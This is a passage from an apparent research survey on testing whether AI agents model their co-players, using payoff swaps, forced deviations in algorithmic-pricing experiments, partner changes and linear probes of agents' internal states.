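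The level that Ferraz and colleagues fitted to people is hard to reconcile with Kneeland's results. Her shares imply an average of at least 0.93 + 0.71 + 0.44 + 0.22 = 2.3 steps, more than twice that level. One reason may be that a dominant action at one end of a ring gives people an obvious place to start reasoning. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2020), in *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games*, warn that the choice of game can distort the measured order of rationality, and propose a new class of ring games to reduce the problem.

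### Recall, labels and scale

Language models can also fail a payoff swap because they recognise a famous game and play its usual strategy. Zhang and Sarkar cite work by Georgousis and colleagues in which models kept playing the familiar strategy after a change in payoffs moved the equilibrium. Zhang and Sarkar's own five-player ring game uses Kneeland's layout but keeps all the payoffs fixed, so it doesn't test for this.

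Familiar labels don't always override payoffs, though. In one check in *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026), the action that normally counts as cooperation was labelled DEFECT, and new payoffs made it strictly dominant. One model chose it in 100 per cent of cases and another in 97.5 per cent. This shows that the models responded to their own payoffs, which is necessary for strategic play but doesn't require reasoning about the co-player.

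Rescaling the payoffs can also change a model's play, even though it has no strategic meaning. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that multiplying the payoffs by a positive number shifted the cooperation rates of five commercial models, although the predicted effect was zero. In Foster's game, Gemma 4 answering without reasoning chose Left at k = 8 in 20.8, 39.8 and 24.8 per cent of cases as the base prize rose from $10 to $1,000. Since rescaling alone can move play by 19 points, a similar shift after a payoff swap is weak evidence that a model is responding to incentives.

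Some agents that read payoffs can't be tested this way in the games they were built for. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) describes training a language model on a new zero-sum game at every step, and in a zero-sum game the co-player's payoffs can't change without changing the agent's own.

### A protocol for games 1 and 2

The running example needs only a few additions to deal with these problems.

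1. Show the agent both players' payoffs in game 1 or game 2. Say nothing about the co-player's habits, give no feedback, and clear the agent's memory before each play.
2. Use neutral letters for the actions, and vary both the letters and the order of the actions. Use every layout equally often in each game.
3. Add a sham change, which is game 1 with 5 added to all of Column's payoffs. This leaves both players' incentives as they were. Adding a constant is a better sham than rescaling, because a quantal player should become less noisy when the payoffs grow.
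4. Add game 6, the earlier control for the welfare rule, in which Column gets the extra 5 only when Row plays B.
5. Add a dominance check, such as the grabbing game with z = 5, in which grabbing always pays Row 5 more but lowers the sum.
6. Repeat all the games in random order.

The table gives the probability of T in the first four games and of leaving things alone in the last. The two-step player discards dominated actions and then follows the welfare rule.

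| Row's rule | Game 1 | Game 2 | Sham | Game 6 | Grabbing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-2, λ = 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.007 |
| Level-1, λ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.007 |
| Welfare | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two-step | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The dominance check excludes the pure welfare rule, and game 6 is needed to exclude the two-step player. Game 2 is game 1 with both players' actions renamed, so after the labels have been shuffled, both games measure how often Row chooses the action that matches Column's dominant one. A Row player that habitually chooses the first-listed action does this half the time, the same rate as random play.

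Detecting the difference between probabilities of 0.68 and 0.32 at the 5 per cent level, with an 80 per cent chance of success, takes about 30 plays per game. For a level-2 player in the quantal cognitive hierarchy model, whose probabilities are 0.61 and 0.39, it takes about 80 plays per game. Showing that play did not change takes more data. With 30 plays each of game 1 and game 6, the margin of error on the difference is about 24 percentage points, and reducing it to 10 takes about 170 plays of each. Thirty plays of each game are enough to rule out an agent that always follows the welfare rule, but not one that follows it occasionally.

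These figures assume that the plays are independent, but repeated answers to one prompt may not be. For 65 of Foster's 72 prompt versions at k = 4 and k = 8, Gemma 4 with reasoning, playing as Row, gave the same answer in all 40 replies. Thirty replies to a single prompt can therefore provide little more information than one. It is better to spread the plays over many layouts and calculate the uncertainty from the variation between layouts, as Foster does.

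### If play does not change

An agent that plays T equally often in games 1 and 2 may be ignoring incentives altogether, in which case it will probably fail the dominance check too. If it reliably grabs in that check, it follows its own payoffs, and its unchanged play between games 1 and 2 fits a player that reasons only one step.

Such a player may be unable to reason further, or may expect Column to act at random. Telling the agent that Column always picks its own best action would distinguish the two cases. Zhang and Sarkar's language models could reason up to ten steps when the prompt described the opponent's reasoning, so a null result without such a description doesn't show that a model can't reason further.

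The agent may also have learned the co-player's behaviour from experience. An agent that trained for a long time with a Column that always played L will expect L in both games, and play T in both. A level-1 player would play 50:50 instead, but neither agent changes its play between games 1 and 2. The trained agent may predict its co-player very well, and if Column keeps playing L, it is right to ignore the new payoffs. A null result is therefore evidence against predicting the co-player from its incentives, but not against opponent modelling in general. To test whether the agent tracks what its co-player does, the experimenter has to change the co-player's behaviour and keep the payoffs fixed.

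## Evidence from changing the co-player's behaviour

An experimenter can change the co-player's behaviour by pairing the agent with a partner it hasn't played with before, replacing the partner mid-episode, or overriding one of the partner's moves (a forced deviation). These tests suit ordinary trained policies because they don't require the agent to read a payoff table.

### Measuring the cost of not adapting

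An agent may change its play when its partner changes and still play worse than before. A better measure is the payoff it loses relative to the best response to each co-player. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, define this loss over an episode of T rounds as

loss = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ),

where rₜ is the agent's reward in round t and r*ₜ is the reward that the best response to this co-player would have earned. The best response here is a plan for the whole episode. Against tit-for-tat, defecting earns the most in any single round of a prisoner's dilemma, but cooperating earns more over many rounds. The best response also knows the partner from the start, so even a good learner usually loses something early on.

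The running total is more informative than the final figure. In the example from the section on learning rules, Column switched from L to R after eight rounds, so Row's best action, which earns 1 per round, changed from T to B. The table shows the fictitious player and the Q-learner from that example, which both choose T when tied, and two players that don't learn.

| Row's total loss after | Round 8 | Round 9 | Round 16 | Round 24 |
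|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fictitious play | 0 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Always T | 0 | 1 | 8 | 16 |
| Coin toss (average) | 4 | 4.5 | 8 | 12 |

After 16 rounds, three of the four players have lost 8. Only the fictitious player stops losing soon afterwards, which shows it has adapted.

The Q-learner has the smallest loss even though it holds no beliefs about Column, so the loss measures how well an agent adapts to its co-player but is weak evidence of how it adapts. Riemer and colleagues accept this, and their definition deliberately doesn't require an explicit model of the co-player.

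### Forced deviations in pricing

The best-known forced-deviation test comes from economics. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two independent Q-learners set prices in a simulated market. Each seller had 15 possible prices and a memory of only the previous period's two prices, which gives 225 possible states. In the main experiment, the sellers' profits reached about 85 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

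Calvano and colleagues then forced one seller to undercut the other for a single period. The rival responded by lowering its own price, for example by about 13 per cent, from 1.78 to roughly 1.54. Both sellers then returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the undercutting seller earned less overall than it would have by keeping its old price. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the sellers had learned to punish undercutting.

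Their controls support this reading. Sellers without memory, which can't punish anyone, earned little more than competitive profits. When the sellers gave little weight to future profits, the gain fell to 16 per cent. After a small forced price cut, both sellers lowered their prices further, which Calvano and colleagues found hard to explain as a system returning to its resting point.

But Epivent and Lambin (2024) observed in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* that price rises also set off price wars. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) confirmed this in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, using 1,024 pairs of sellers whose policies they froze after training. When they forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other cut its price in 960 pairs, to about 1.51 on average. This shows that the reaction isn't specific to undercutting, but it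 doesn't refute punishment, because a punishment rule may react to any departure from the agreed price.

They also found a simpler explanation for the return to high prices. Two frozen policies always map a given pair of prices to the same next pair, so prices must eventually become constant or repeat in a cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of policies, all 225 starting points led to the same constant prices or cycle, so prices would have returned there after any disturbance. A lookup table need not return prices smoothly, so the further price cuts don't show which explanation is right.

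Changing the partner was more revealing, because it showed that the sellers had learned to respond to one partner's prices and couldn't adjust to another's. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, sellers averaged 0.669 with their training partner and 0.134 with a seller from another training run. When paired with a scripted seller that would cooperate until undercut and then charge the competitive price forever, 77 per cent of the trained sellers undercut it within four periods.

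Estimates of payoff loss conflict. Calvano and colleagues reported that their sellers lost only about 0.2 per cent relative to the best response, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the best plan against each frozen partner would earn 17.5 per cent more on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret the 0.2 per cent figure as the gain from changing one move and then returning to the learned policy, which would make the two results compatible. But Calvano and colleagues describe their benchmark as a best response to the rival's final strategy, so the difference is worth checking independently. Training also differed between the studies, and with the original stopping rule the gain was 10.4 per cent, although that figure comes from only five pairs.

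Other evidence favours punishment. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that the punishment pattern appeared in every run that reached equilibrium play and varied less than in the 2020 experiments. But its test again forces a seller to make the price cut that brings the highest immediate profit, so it would be useful to force a price rise as well. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) applies similar punishment analyses to language models, where tests with forced price rises and new partners would be just as useful.

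Even genuine punishment can come from a very simple rule. According to *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), the most successful algorithms in a simplified market learn win-stay lose-shift. In a prisoner's dilemma, this rule cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round and defects otherwise. After one forced defection, two such players both defect once and then cooperate again. The rule fits in a table with four entries and doesn't predict the partner's behaviour. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) shows that algorithms can even sustain high prices by punishing themselves, with strategies that don't depend on the rival's actions.

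### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proved that high prices don't require punishment either. In its model, one seller uses a no-regret algorithm, while the other can draw its prices from a fixed distribution and ignore everything its rival does.

For example, suppose customers buy from the cheaper seller at any price up to 1, and the goods cost nothing to make. Seller 2 charges either 1 or 0.4, at random with equal probability. If seller 1 charges just under 0.4, it always wins the customer and earns nearly 0.4. If it charges just under 1, it wins only half the time but earns nearly 0.5 on average. Just under 1 is therefore its best single price, and a no-regret seller 1 learns to charge it. Customers pay about 0.70 on average, whereas competition would push the price close to 0. Seller 2 never reacts to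 seller 1, so it can't be threatening seller 1.

The theorem covers every no-regret algorithm and any second seller that earns at least as much as it would from random prices. Prices then stay within a constant factor of the monopoly price. The proven constants are small, but numerical evidence suggests the factor is at least 2/e, or about 0.74.

Later work disputes whether to call this collusion. *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (2026) objects that collusion takes two willing parties, and here seller 1 is competing normally. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) points out that an audit of both sellers would catch seller 2. A seller fails the audit if it could have earned more by replacing every use of one of its prices with another price. Seller 2 fails because it sells nothing when it charges a price of 1, and would have won the customer by charging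 slightly less than seller 1.

Mistakes can also raise prices. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) traces high prices to sellers that estimate demand with a wrong model and then optimise as if it were right. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) attributes the high prices in earlier experiments either to learned tit-for-tat or to statistical errors. A high price is therefore weak evidence that a seller reacts to its rival, and even weaker evidence that it models its rival.

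### Predicting a co-player and using the prediction

With language models, an experimenter can test prediction separately from action by asking the model what its partner will do next. Riemer and colleagues did this in repeated games of 100 rounds. In the simplest case, the model played rock-paper-scissors against a partner that always made the same move. They also used a prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to choose the same action but disagree about which one.

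The table compares each model's actual loss with the loss it would have had by best responding to its own predictions. The counting program, a simple baseline, predicts from the frequencies of past moves and learns its actions by a form of Q-learning. Each partner repeats a single action. The games have different payoffs, so losses are comparable only within a game.

| Player and game | Correct predictions | Actual loss per round | Loss per round if it had acted on its predictions |
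|---|---|---|---|
| Counting program, rock-paper-scissors | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama-2 70B, rock-paper-scissors | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, rock-paper-scissors | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, battle of the sexes | 97.3% | 2.06 | 0.22 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, prisoner's dilemma | 97.8% | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B, rock-paper-scissors | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Llama-2 70B predicted its partner's moves almost perfectly but played about as badly as random play, which has an expected payoff of −1 per round. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this a knowing-doing gap.

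Even when the prompt included its partner's actual next move, Llama-3 70B did worse than the counting program. It lost 0.24 per round in rock-paper-scissors and 0.84 in the prisoner's dilemma, while the program lost 0.08 and 0.09. Riemer and colleagues attribute much of this to the model's difficulty in reasoning over long prompts. In the prisoner's dilemma, the model did much better when they removed either the payoff table or the record of past moves.

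Conversely, the distilled DeepSeek-R1 played well in rock-paper-scissors but predicted its partner's moves poorly when asked. Its success against tit-for-tat-style partners also varied by game. It lost only 0.05 per round in the battle of the sexes but 4.79 in the prisoner's dilemma, where the counting program lost 0.25.

These models date from 2023 to early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The separation between predicting a partner's behaviour and adapting to it matters more. A model may correctly answer "what will your partner do?" without using the prediction to choose its moves. It may also answer wrongly and still adapt, because the prediction prompt and the move prompt may draw on different computations.

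### Inferring the partner within an episode

Training can give a policy a reason to work out who its partner is. Weis and colleagues, whose sequence models learned to approach a best response within an episode, used a 100-round repeated prisoner's dilemma. In half of the training episodes, the agent played another learning agent. In the other half, it played a simple partner whose probability of cooperating depended only on the previous round's outcome. These probabilities were drawn at random. The agent was not told which partner it had, so it could find out only from the moves.

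Weis and colleagues ran two control experiments in which the learning agents didn't need to infer who their partner was. In one, they told the agents who the partner was, and in the other, they trained the agents without the simple partners. In both experiments the agents learned to defect against each other, whereas the original training led to cooperation. Needing to infer the partner's identity therefore affected what the agents learned.

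The simple partners kept the same strategy throughout each episode. Adapting to a switch halfway through would be harder, and a slow reaction would be difficult to interpret. An agent that has only met partners who never change has good reason to rely on its early observations, just as the fictitious player relies on its eight observations of L. It could model its first partner in detail and still take a long time to detect the switch to a second. A fair comparison would be with an agent whose training included switches.

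### Tit-for-tat responds without a model

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a policy can respond to every change of partner without modelling any partner. In the version from the section on potential games, players get 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Against a partner that always defects, tit-for-tat gets 1 less than the best response in the first round and matches it afterwards. Against another tit-for-tat player, it matches the best response until the last round, when defecting would give it 5 instead of 3. A test with these two partners would make tit-for-tat look like an agent that identifies its partner and adjusts, although it only copies the partner's last move.

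Pairing tit-for-tat with a partner that always cooperates shows that it doesn't choose the best response to that partner, because it earns 3 per round when it could earn 5 by defecting. A more direct test is to compare how a policy acts after two histories that end in the same way but differ earlier.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, both histories | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
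| Partner, history A | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| Partner, history B | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |

The agent makes the same moves in both histories, and both end with mutual cooperation. The histories differ only in round 3, when only the partner in history A retaliates for the agent's defection.

Suppose the agent thinks its partner is equally likely to be a tit-for-tat player or an unconditional cooperator, and that either type makes the wrong move 5 per cent of the time. Only round 3 distinguishes the two types, so the probability of tit-for-tat becomes 0.95 after history A and 0.05 after history B. If many rounds remain, the agent should cooperate after A and defect after B.

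| Agent's rule | Next move after A | Next move after B |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the type and best responds | Cooperate | Defect |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Grim trigger (defects forever after any defection by the partner) | Defect | Cooperate |
| Cooperates as often as the partner has so far | Cooperate 75% of the time | Cooperate |

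To show opponent modelling, the agent's behaviour must differ between the two histories in the direction that best response predicts, since the last two rules also produce a difference. Here, the agent that infers its partner's type exploits the more cooperative partner, while the rules that reward good behaviour cooperate more with that partner.

A policy with a slightly longer memory could pass this test with a rule such as "defect if the partner failed to retaliate two rounds ago". The experimenter can guard against this by moving the informative round further back and adding more rounds of mutual cooperation after it. Language models can read the history in the prompt. For other policies, it is best to use histories that occurred during training, because an agent that never defects may respond oddly to a record that shows it defecting. The agents that Weis and colleagues trained would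 be good candidates, since they trained with a family of partners that includes both types.

### When adapting isn't necessary

Some policies do well without adapting. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing uniformly at random guarantees an average payoff of zero against any partner. An agent that does this may be playing safe rather than failing to notice its partner's habits. The loss still counts every missed chance to exploit those habits, so a high loss shows that the agent didn't exploit its partner but doesn't show that it couldn't.

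In other tests, a single policy is the best response to every partner. Riemer and colleagues propose checking for this by drawing two partners at random from the test set, playing the best response to one against the other, and calculating the average loss. In rock-paper-scissors against partners that repeat one move, the average loss is 1 per round, so adapting matters a great deal.

In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, the check gives 0 if the partners are an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector, because always defecting is the best response to both. Adding a tit-for-tat partner raises it to 0.7 per round. The partners in Riemer and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma each play a single action, so the check gives 0 there too. Mixtral's loss in that game could therefore reflect either a preference for cooperating or a failure to use its predictions.

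The state of the game can also reveal the partner's type. In a cooking game, an unskilled partner might leave pots empty. An agent that fills any empty pot it sees will do more of the work with an unskilled partner than with a skilled one, so it appears to adjust to the partner's skill. The remedy is similar to the one for tit-for-tat. The experimenter lets the agent watch different partners, then starts it from exactly the same state each time and checks whether it acts differently.

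In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2027) measured how much modelling the opponent helps in different conditions. Two agents competed for food on a grid where fog limited their view to two squares around them (thick fog) or five (thin fog). One learner had a module that used its recent observations to map where the opponent was probably heading. The baseline was the same network without this map. Both trained against a forager that went for the nearest food it believed was there. The new opponents were a forager that picked its targets at random and a tracker that saw through the fog and tried to get between the learner and its food.

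The table shows the module's advantage over the baseline on the map with scattered food, where an even split is 3.5 items each. The "blanked" columns show the results with the predicted map set to zero after training.

| Opponent | Thick fog | Thick fog, blanked | Thin fog | Thin fog, blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-food forager (training) | +0.64 | −0.47 | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Random-target forager (new) | +0.31 | −0.37 | +0.52 | +0.28 |
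| Tracker (new) | +0.12 | −0.26 | +0.02 | −0.10 |

The module helped against both foragers but hardly at all against the tracker. Petran and Edelkamp explain that a forager's target is new information to the learner, whereas the tracker targets the learner, which already knows its own position. The advantage mostly disappeared where food was plentiful, because losing one item to the opponent made little difference.

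These results come from a setting where the baseline trained well. With a less stable training method, the module's advantage on the map with plentiful food and thick fog was 0.57 against the training opponent, and still 0.53 after blanking. In that case, the module had mainly helped the network train, and the finished policy barely used its predictions. A higher score than a baseline therefore does not by itself show that an agent acts on a model of its opponent.

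The numbers are rough because each setting had only three training runs. The baseline lacked the record of past observations that the module used. Blanking also gives the network an input that never occurred in training, which could lower its score by itself. The random-target forager was new to the learner, but it had appeared in an earlier stage of the module's training.

### Could it all be a lookup table?

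Every test in this section faces the objection that any finite set of reactions could come from a table that lists what to do after each history, without a model of any other agent. Each pricing algorithm's policy is such a table, with 225 entries. Someone who knew any of these tests in advance, including the comparison of histories A and B, could write a table that passes it.

The best reply is to test the agent with co-players it has not met. A prisoner's dilemma has 256 possible histories after four rounds and about 1.1 trillion after 20. Training can cover only a tiny fraction of the 20-round histories, so an agent that keeps choosing well after new ones must be using some feature they share with the familiar ones. The pricing algorithms fail this test, since their high prices mostly disappear when they face a new partner. The agents trained by Weis and colleagues do better. Their simple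 partners came from a continuous range of probabilities, so an agent would almost never meet the same one twice.

The strength of this evidence depends on how unfamiliar the new partner is. A partner that remembers two rounds, or changes its strategy halfway through, is a harder test than a new draw from the training range. An agent can fail the harder test without using a table, because it may have a good model of the partners it trained with and a poor one of others.

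Generalisation also doesn't show what the agent keeps track of, because different methods can work with partners it has never met. Against the simple partners, the agent could count how often the partner cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes and plan a response. It could also keep running averages of its own rewards in those four situations, as a Q-learner does, without predicting the partner.

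Changing the agent's own payoffs partway through an episode can distinguish an agent that has learned how its partner behaves from one that has only averaged its past rewards. The first can work out a new best response immediately, while the second has to learn from new rewards because its averages reflect the old payoffs. This test works for language models and other agents that can read the new payoffs. If a policy never observes its payoffs, the experimenter has to look inside the network for a prediction of the partner's behaviour instead.

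## Evidence from the policy's internal state

If a policy predicts its partner's behaviour, the prediction has to be somewhere in its network's activations. Researchers usually look for it with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a fact, such as the partner's skill, from those activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present. To find out whether the policy uses it, an experimenter has to change the activations and see how the policy then acts.

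### How a probe works

The experimenter first trains the policy and freezes it. The policy then plays many episodes with partners whose skill the experimenter knows. For each episode, the experimenter records the activations h at some layer, perhaps 128 numbers, along with the correct answer. A linear probe gives each possible answer y the score

w_y · h + b_y

and picks the answer with the highest score. Training adjusts only the probe's weights w and b, using some of the episodes, and the rest serve as a test. Most probes are linear because a more powerful classifier could work out the answer by itself from raw traces of the game.

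Accuracy alone is hard to interpret. If 60 per cent of partners are fast, a probe that always answers "fast" is right 60 per cent of the time. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) therefore reports a probe's recovery, which is

(accuracy − majority share) / (1 − majority share),

where the majority share is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. In this example, an accuracy of 80 per cent gives a recovery of 0.5.

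A probe also needs a baseline from public information, because the policy's input may already contain the answer. The experimenter can train the same kind of probe on the input, or calculate the best possible guess from the input.

Another control is a probe on an untrained copy of the network. Random weights combine the inputs in ways that can make a fact easier for the probe to read, and a recurrent network with random weights keeps traces of earlier inputs. Only accuracy above that of the probe on the untrained copy is due to the network's training.

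Finally, the test should use partners or games that the probe didn't train on. Otherwise the probe may only learn to recognise each partner and output its label.

A probe can pass all these controls and still appear to find a partner model in an agent that has none. In the section on learning rules, a Q-learner played games 1 and 2 against a Column that always chose its dominant action. After eight rounds, the Q-learner's estimate for T minus its estimate for B was about 0.50 in game 1 and −0.75 in game 2. A linear probe could therefore decode Column's usual action perfectly from these estimates, even though the agent only averages its own rewards.

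### Predicting where partners will go

In an early study, *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three agents to cover three landmarks without colliding. They then recorded 4,000 episodes and trained linear probes on one agent's activations to predict where each of the others would end up.

Probes on agents trained in the ordinary way were misleadingly accurate, because the agents had settled on a fixed division of the landmarks and a probe could often be right by always giving the same answer. Matiisen and colleagues therefore probed agents whose order had been shuffled in every training episode, so that none could rely on fixed assumptions about the others. Probes on the first hidden layer of these agents were right 50 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. They did better than probes on the observations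 or the second hidden layer, and probes on the agent's actions were close to chance.

This is weaker evidence of reading intentions than it may seem. The network had no memory, and its input gave the other agents' positions but not their velocities, so an agent couldn't tell which way another was moving. The probes also beat chance at the first time step. The first layer may only compute which agent is closest to each landmark, and this is hard to read linearly from raw coordinates. An untrained layer might also make it easier to read, but Matiisen and colleagues didn't report that control.

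They also paired single agents with two partners that each always went to one fixed landmark, leaving one of the three landmarks free. The table shows one ordinary training run. The first figure in each cell is how often the agent covered that landmark when playing successfully with its training partners. The second is how often the team covered all three landmarks when that one was free.

| | Landmark 1 | Landmark 2 | Landmark 3 |
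|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 74% / 65% | 25% / 42% | 1% / 3% |
| Agent 2 | 25% / 28% | 75% / 75% | 0% / 2% |
| Agent 3 | 1% / 5% | 0% / 2% | 99% / 78% |

The agents managed when their usual landmark was free but mostly failed when it wasn't. Agents trained with shuffling did about as well with fixed partners as with trained ones.

The successful probes and the failures come from differently trained agents. The agents whose activations revealed their partners' targets were also the ones that coped with unfamiliar partners. These findings therefore don't show that agents represent their partners' goals but ignore them.

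### Partners of different speeds

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, gave their agents a stronger reason to keep track of a partner. They used Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn reward for each soup they deliver. The partners differed in how many time steps they had to wait between actions, and each had separate waits for preparing ingredients (task 1) and serving soup (task 2).

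The learning agent had a recurrent network with 128 memory units and learned only from the game's reward. It couldn't observe the waits, but it had an extra action that set which task its partner worked on. When Mon-Williams and colleagues made the agent faster, it learned to play without regard to its partner, and when they made it slower, it struggled to learn a good policy.

They compared this agent with three others.

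| Agent | Memory | Varied training partners | Can assign tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Memoryless | No | Yes | Yes |
| Single-partner | Yes | No | Yes |
| No-influence | Yes | Yes | No |

Across five kitchen layouts, the full agent earned more reward than the memoryless and single-partner agents and was better at giving partners the task they were faster at.

Mon-Williams and colleagues then recorded the recurrent agents' memory states over 20 episodes with each of 46 partners in each layout, and trained linear probes to predict the partner's speed at each task from these states. At the start of an episode, the probes were no more accurate than probes trained on random numbers. Accuracy then rose for all three recurrent agents, and was highest for the full agent and lowest for the no-influence agent.

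Training did not reward the single-partner agent for distinguishing between partners, yet its memory still contained some information about their speed. This agent can serve as a rough substitute for an untrained network, a control that Mon-Williams and colleagues don't report. The full agent's lead over the single-partner agent is good evidence that training with varied partners made a difference.

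The probes' accuracy is weaker evidence about what the memory contains. Mon-Williams and colleagues split the data by episode, so the probes were tested on partners that were also in their training data. The memory has 128 units, so the average states for 46 partners will generally be linearly independent. A linear probe can then match those states to any set of speeds, even speeds assigned at random. The probes' accuracy therefore shows that the memory distinguishes between partners. Showing that it represents speed on a common scale would require a probe that also predicts speed accurately for partners left out of its training.

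The probe's accuracy could also come partly from the agent's own choices. The full agent tends to give partners their faster task, so a probe that reads the current assignment from memory will partly predict the partner's speed. A probe trained only on the record of assignments would show how much of the accuracy this explains.

The comparison with the no-influence agent has a related problem, because each agent's behaviour affects what it sees of its partners. *When Does Reward Teach State?* deals with this by also probing its networks on random play. Here, one could run the same recorded episodes through all three networks.

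A separate experiment tested whether an agent could adjust to a new partner mid-episode. Half of the training episodes included a partner switch at a random point. In tests on three layouts, a partner that was fast at task 1 and slow at task 2 was replaced at step 300 of 600 by one with the opposite strengths, without resetting the agent's memory. Soup production recovered after the switch, and the agent moved its partner from mostly task 1 to mostly task 2. The agent's average memory state also moved towards the states typical of episodes with the second kind of partner. Because each average covers 300 steps, the averages don't show whether the memory changed before the agent reassigned its partner or as a result.

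In a final experiment, "blind" agents observed only their own position, the direction they faced and what they were holding. Their partners only prepared ingredients and differed in how often they acted at random. With new partners, blind agents that had trained with varied partners averaged 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for the single-partner agent and 1.08 for the memoryless agent.

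The memoryless agent is a poor comparison because an agent that sees only its own square needs memory just to keep track of the kitchen. The gap between 9.43 and 5.8 is more informative, but Mon-Williams and colleagues report no probe results for the blind agents. The gap could come from a routine that works with both good and bad partners.

### Hidden cards in rummy

In *IRumAI*, Mohan (2026) trained a network to play two-player Indian Rummy, in which each player tries to arrange 13 cards into sequences and sets. On each turn, a player draws either the hidden top card of the deck or the visible top card of the discard pile, then discards a card. Mohan recorded the network's activations and the opponent's hand in 6,000 games, trained a linear probe to predict which of the 52 cards the opponent held, and tested the probe on games not used to train it.

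The baseline was a card counter that treats all cards it can't locate as equally likely to be in the opponent's hand. In the table, AUC is the probability that a method ranks a random card from the opponent's hand above a random card from elsewhere. Top-13 recall is the share of the opponent's cards that are among the 13 cards the method ranks highest.

| Method | AUC | Top-13 recall |
|---|---|---|
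| Random guessing | 0.500 | 24.9% |
| Card counting | 0.710 | 37.3% |
| Linear probe | 0.744 | 47.2% |

The probe's AUC was 3.4 points higher than the card counter's, and its recall was 9.9 points higher. On average, it found about 6.1 of the opponent's 13 cards, compared with 4.8 for the card counter.

Mohan concludes that the network extracts information from the opponent's past draws and discards. But some of that information needs no inference, because a card that the opponent took from the discard pile and hasn't discarded since must be in the opponent's hand. The network's input lists these pick-ups and discards, while the card counter treats a picked-up card like any other card whose location is unknown.

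This could account for the whole difference. The card counter's recall implies about 35 unlocated cards on average. Suppose the opponent has kept three cards it picked up in full view. A player who remembers them can fill the other ten guesses at random from the remaining 32 cards, ten of which are in the opponent's hand. The expected recall is (3 + 10 × 10/32)/13, or 47.1 per cent, almost exactly the probe's score. Mohan doesn't report how many such cards opponents usually held, so a probe on the network's input would be a fairer baseline. An untrained network would also be a useful control.

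Even if the network does infer hidden cards, it is inferring part of the game's state rather than the opponent's policy. By Bayes' rule, though, inferring cards from a discard requires some assumption about how players discard. Suppose the opponent discards the seven of hearts, and we want the probability that it holds the eight. Before the discard, that probability is 13/35, or 0.37. If opponents discard the seven 5 per cent of the time when they hold the eight and 15 per cent of the time when they don't, the probability falls to 0.16. If they discard at random, it stays at 0.37.

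A network that infers cards from discards therefore relies on some model of opponents, at least implicitly. That model could be one fixed assumption about all opponents. To test for a model of a particular opponent, the experimenter could have the network play opponents with different discarding habits, then present the same recent moves after different earlier ones. A network that models the individual opponent should infer different cards from the same discard.

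Networks don't always keep such information in a readable form. *SkyNet* (2026) reports that linear probes could not recover the sum of the opponent's hidden cards from its baseline network. Adding training targets raised R², the share of the variation in that sum that the probe explains, to only 0.168.

### Embeddings of whole policies

An embedding is a list of numbers that summarises something more complicated, such as a co-player's policy. *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of making embeddings of policies in two small poker games, Kuhn and Leduc.

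Two of the methods work from records of play. The trajectory encoder learns to give similar embeddings to two records of the same policy against different opponents, and different embeddings to records of different policies. An older method by Grover and colleagues also trains the embedding to help another network imitate the policy's actions. The table shows how often a linear classifier identified the right policy among 500. It also shows how much a linear predictor of the payoff between two policies reduced the squared error compared with always predicting the average.

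| Embedding | Identification, Kuhn | Identification, Leduc | Error reduction, Kuhn | Error reduction, Leduc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory encoder | 47.9% | 57.8% | 47.2% | 8.6% |
| Grover and colleagues | 25.7% | 38.9% | 51.6% | 18.7% |

The trajectory encoder identified players more accurately but predicted payoffs less accurately. A probe may therefore identify a partner accurately and still miss the information that matters for responding to that partner.

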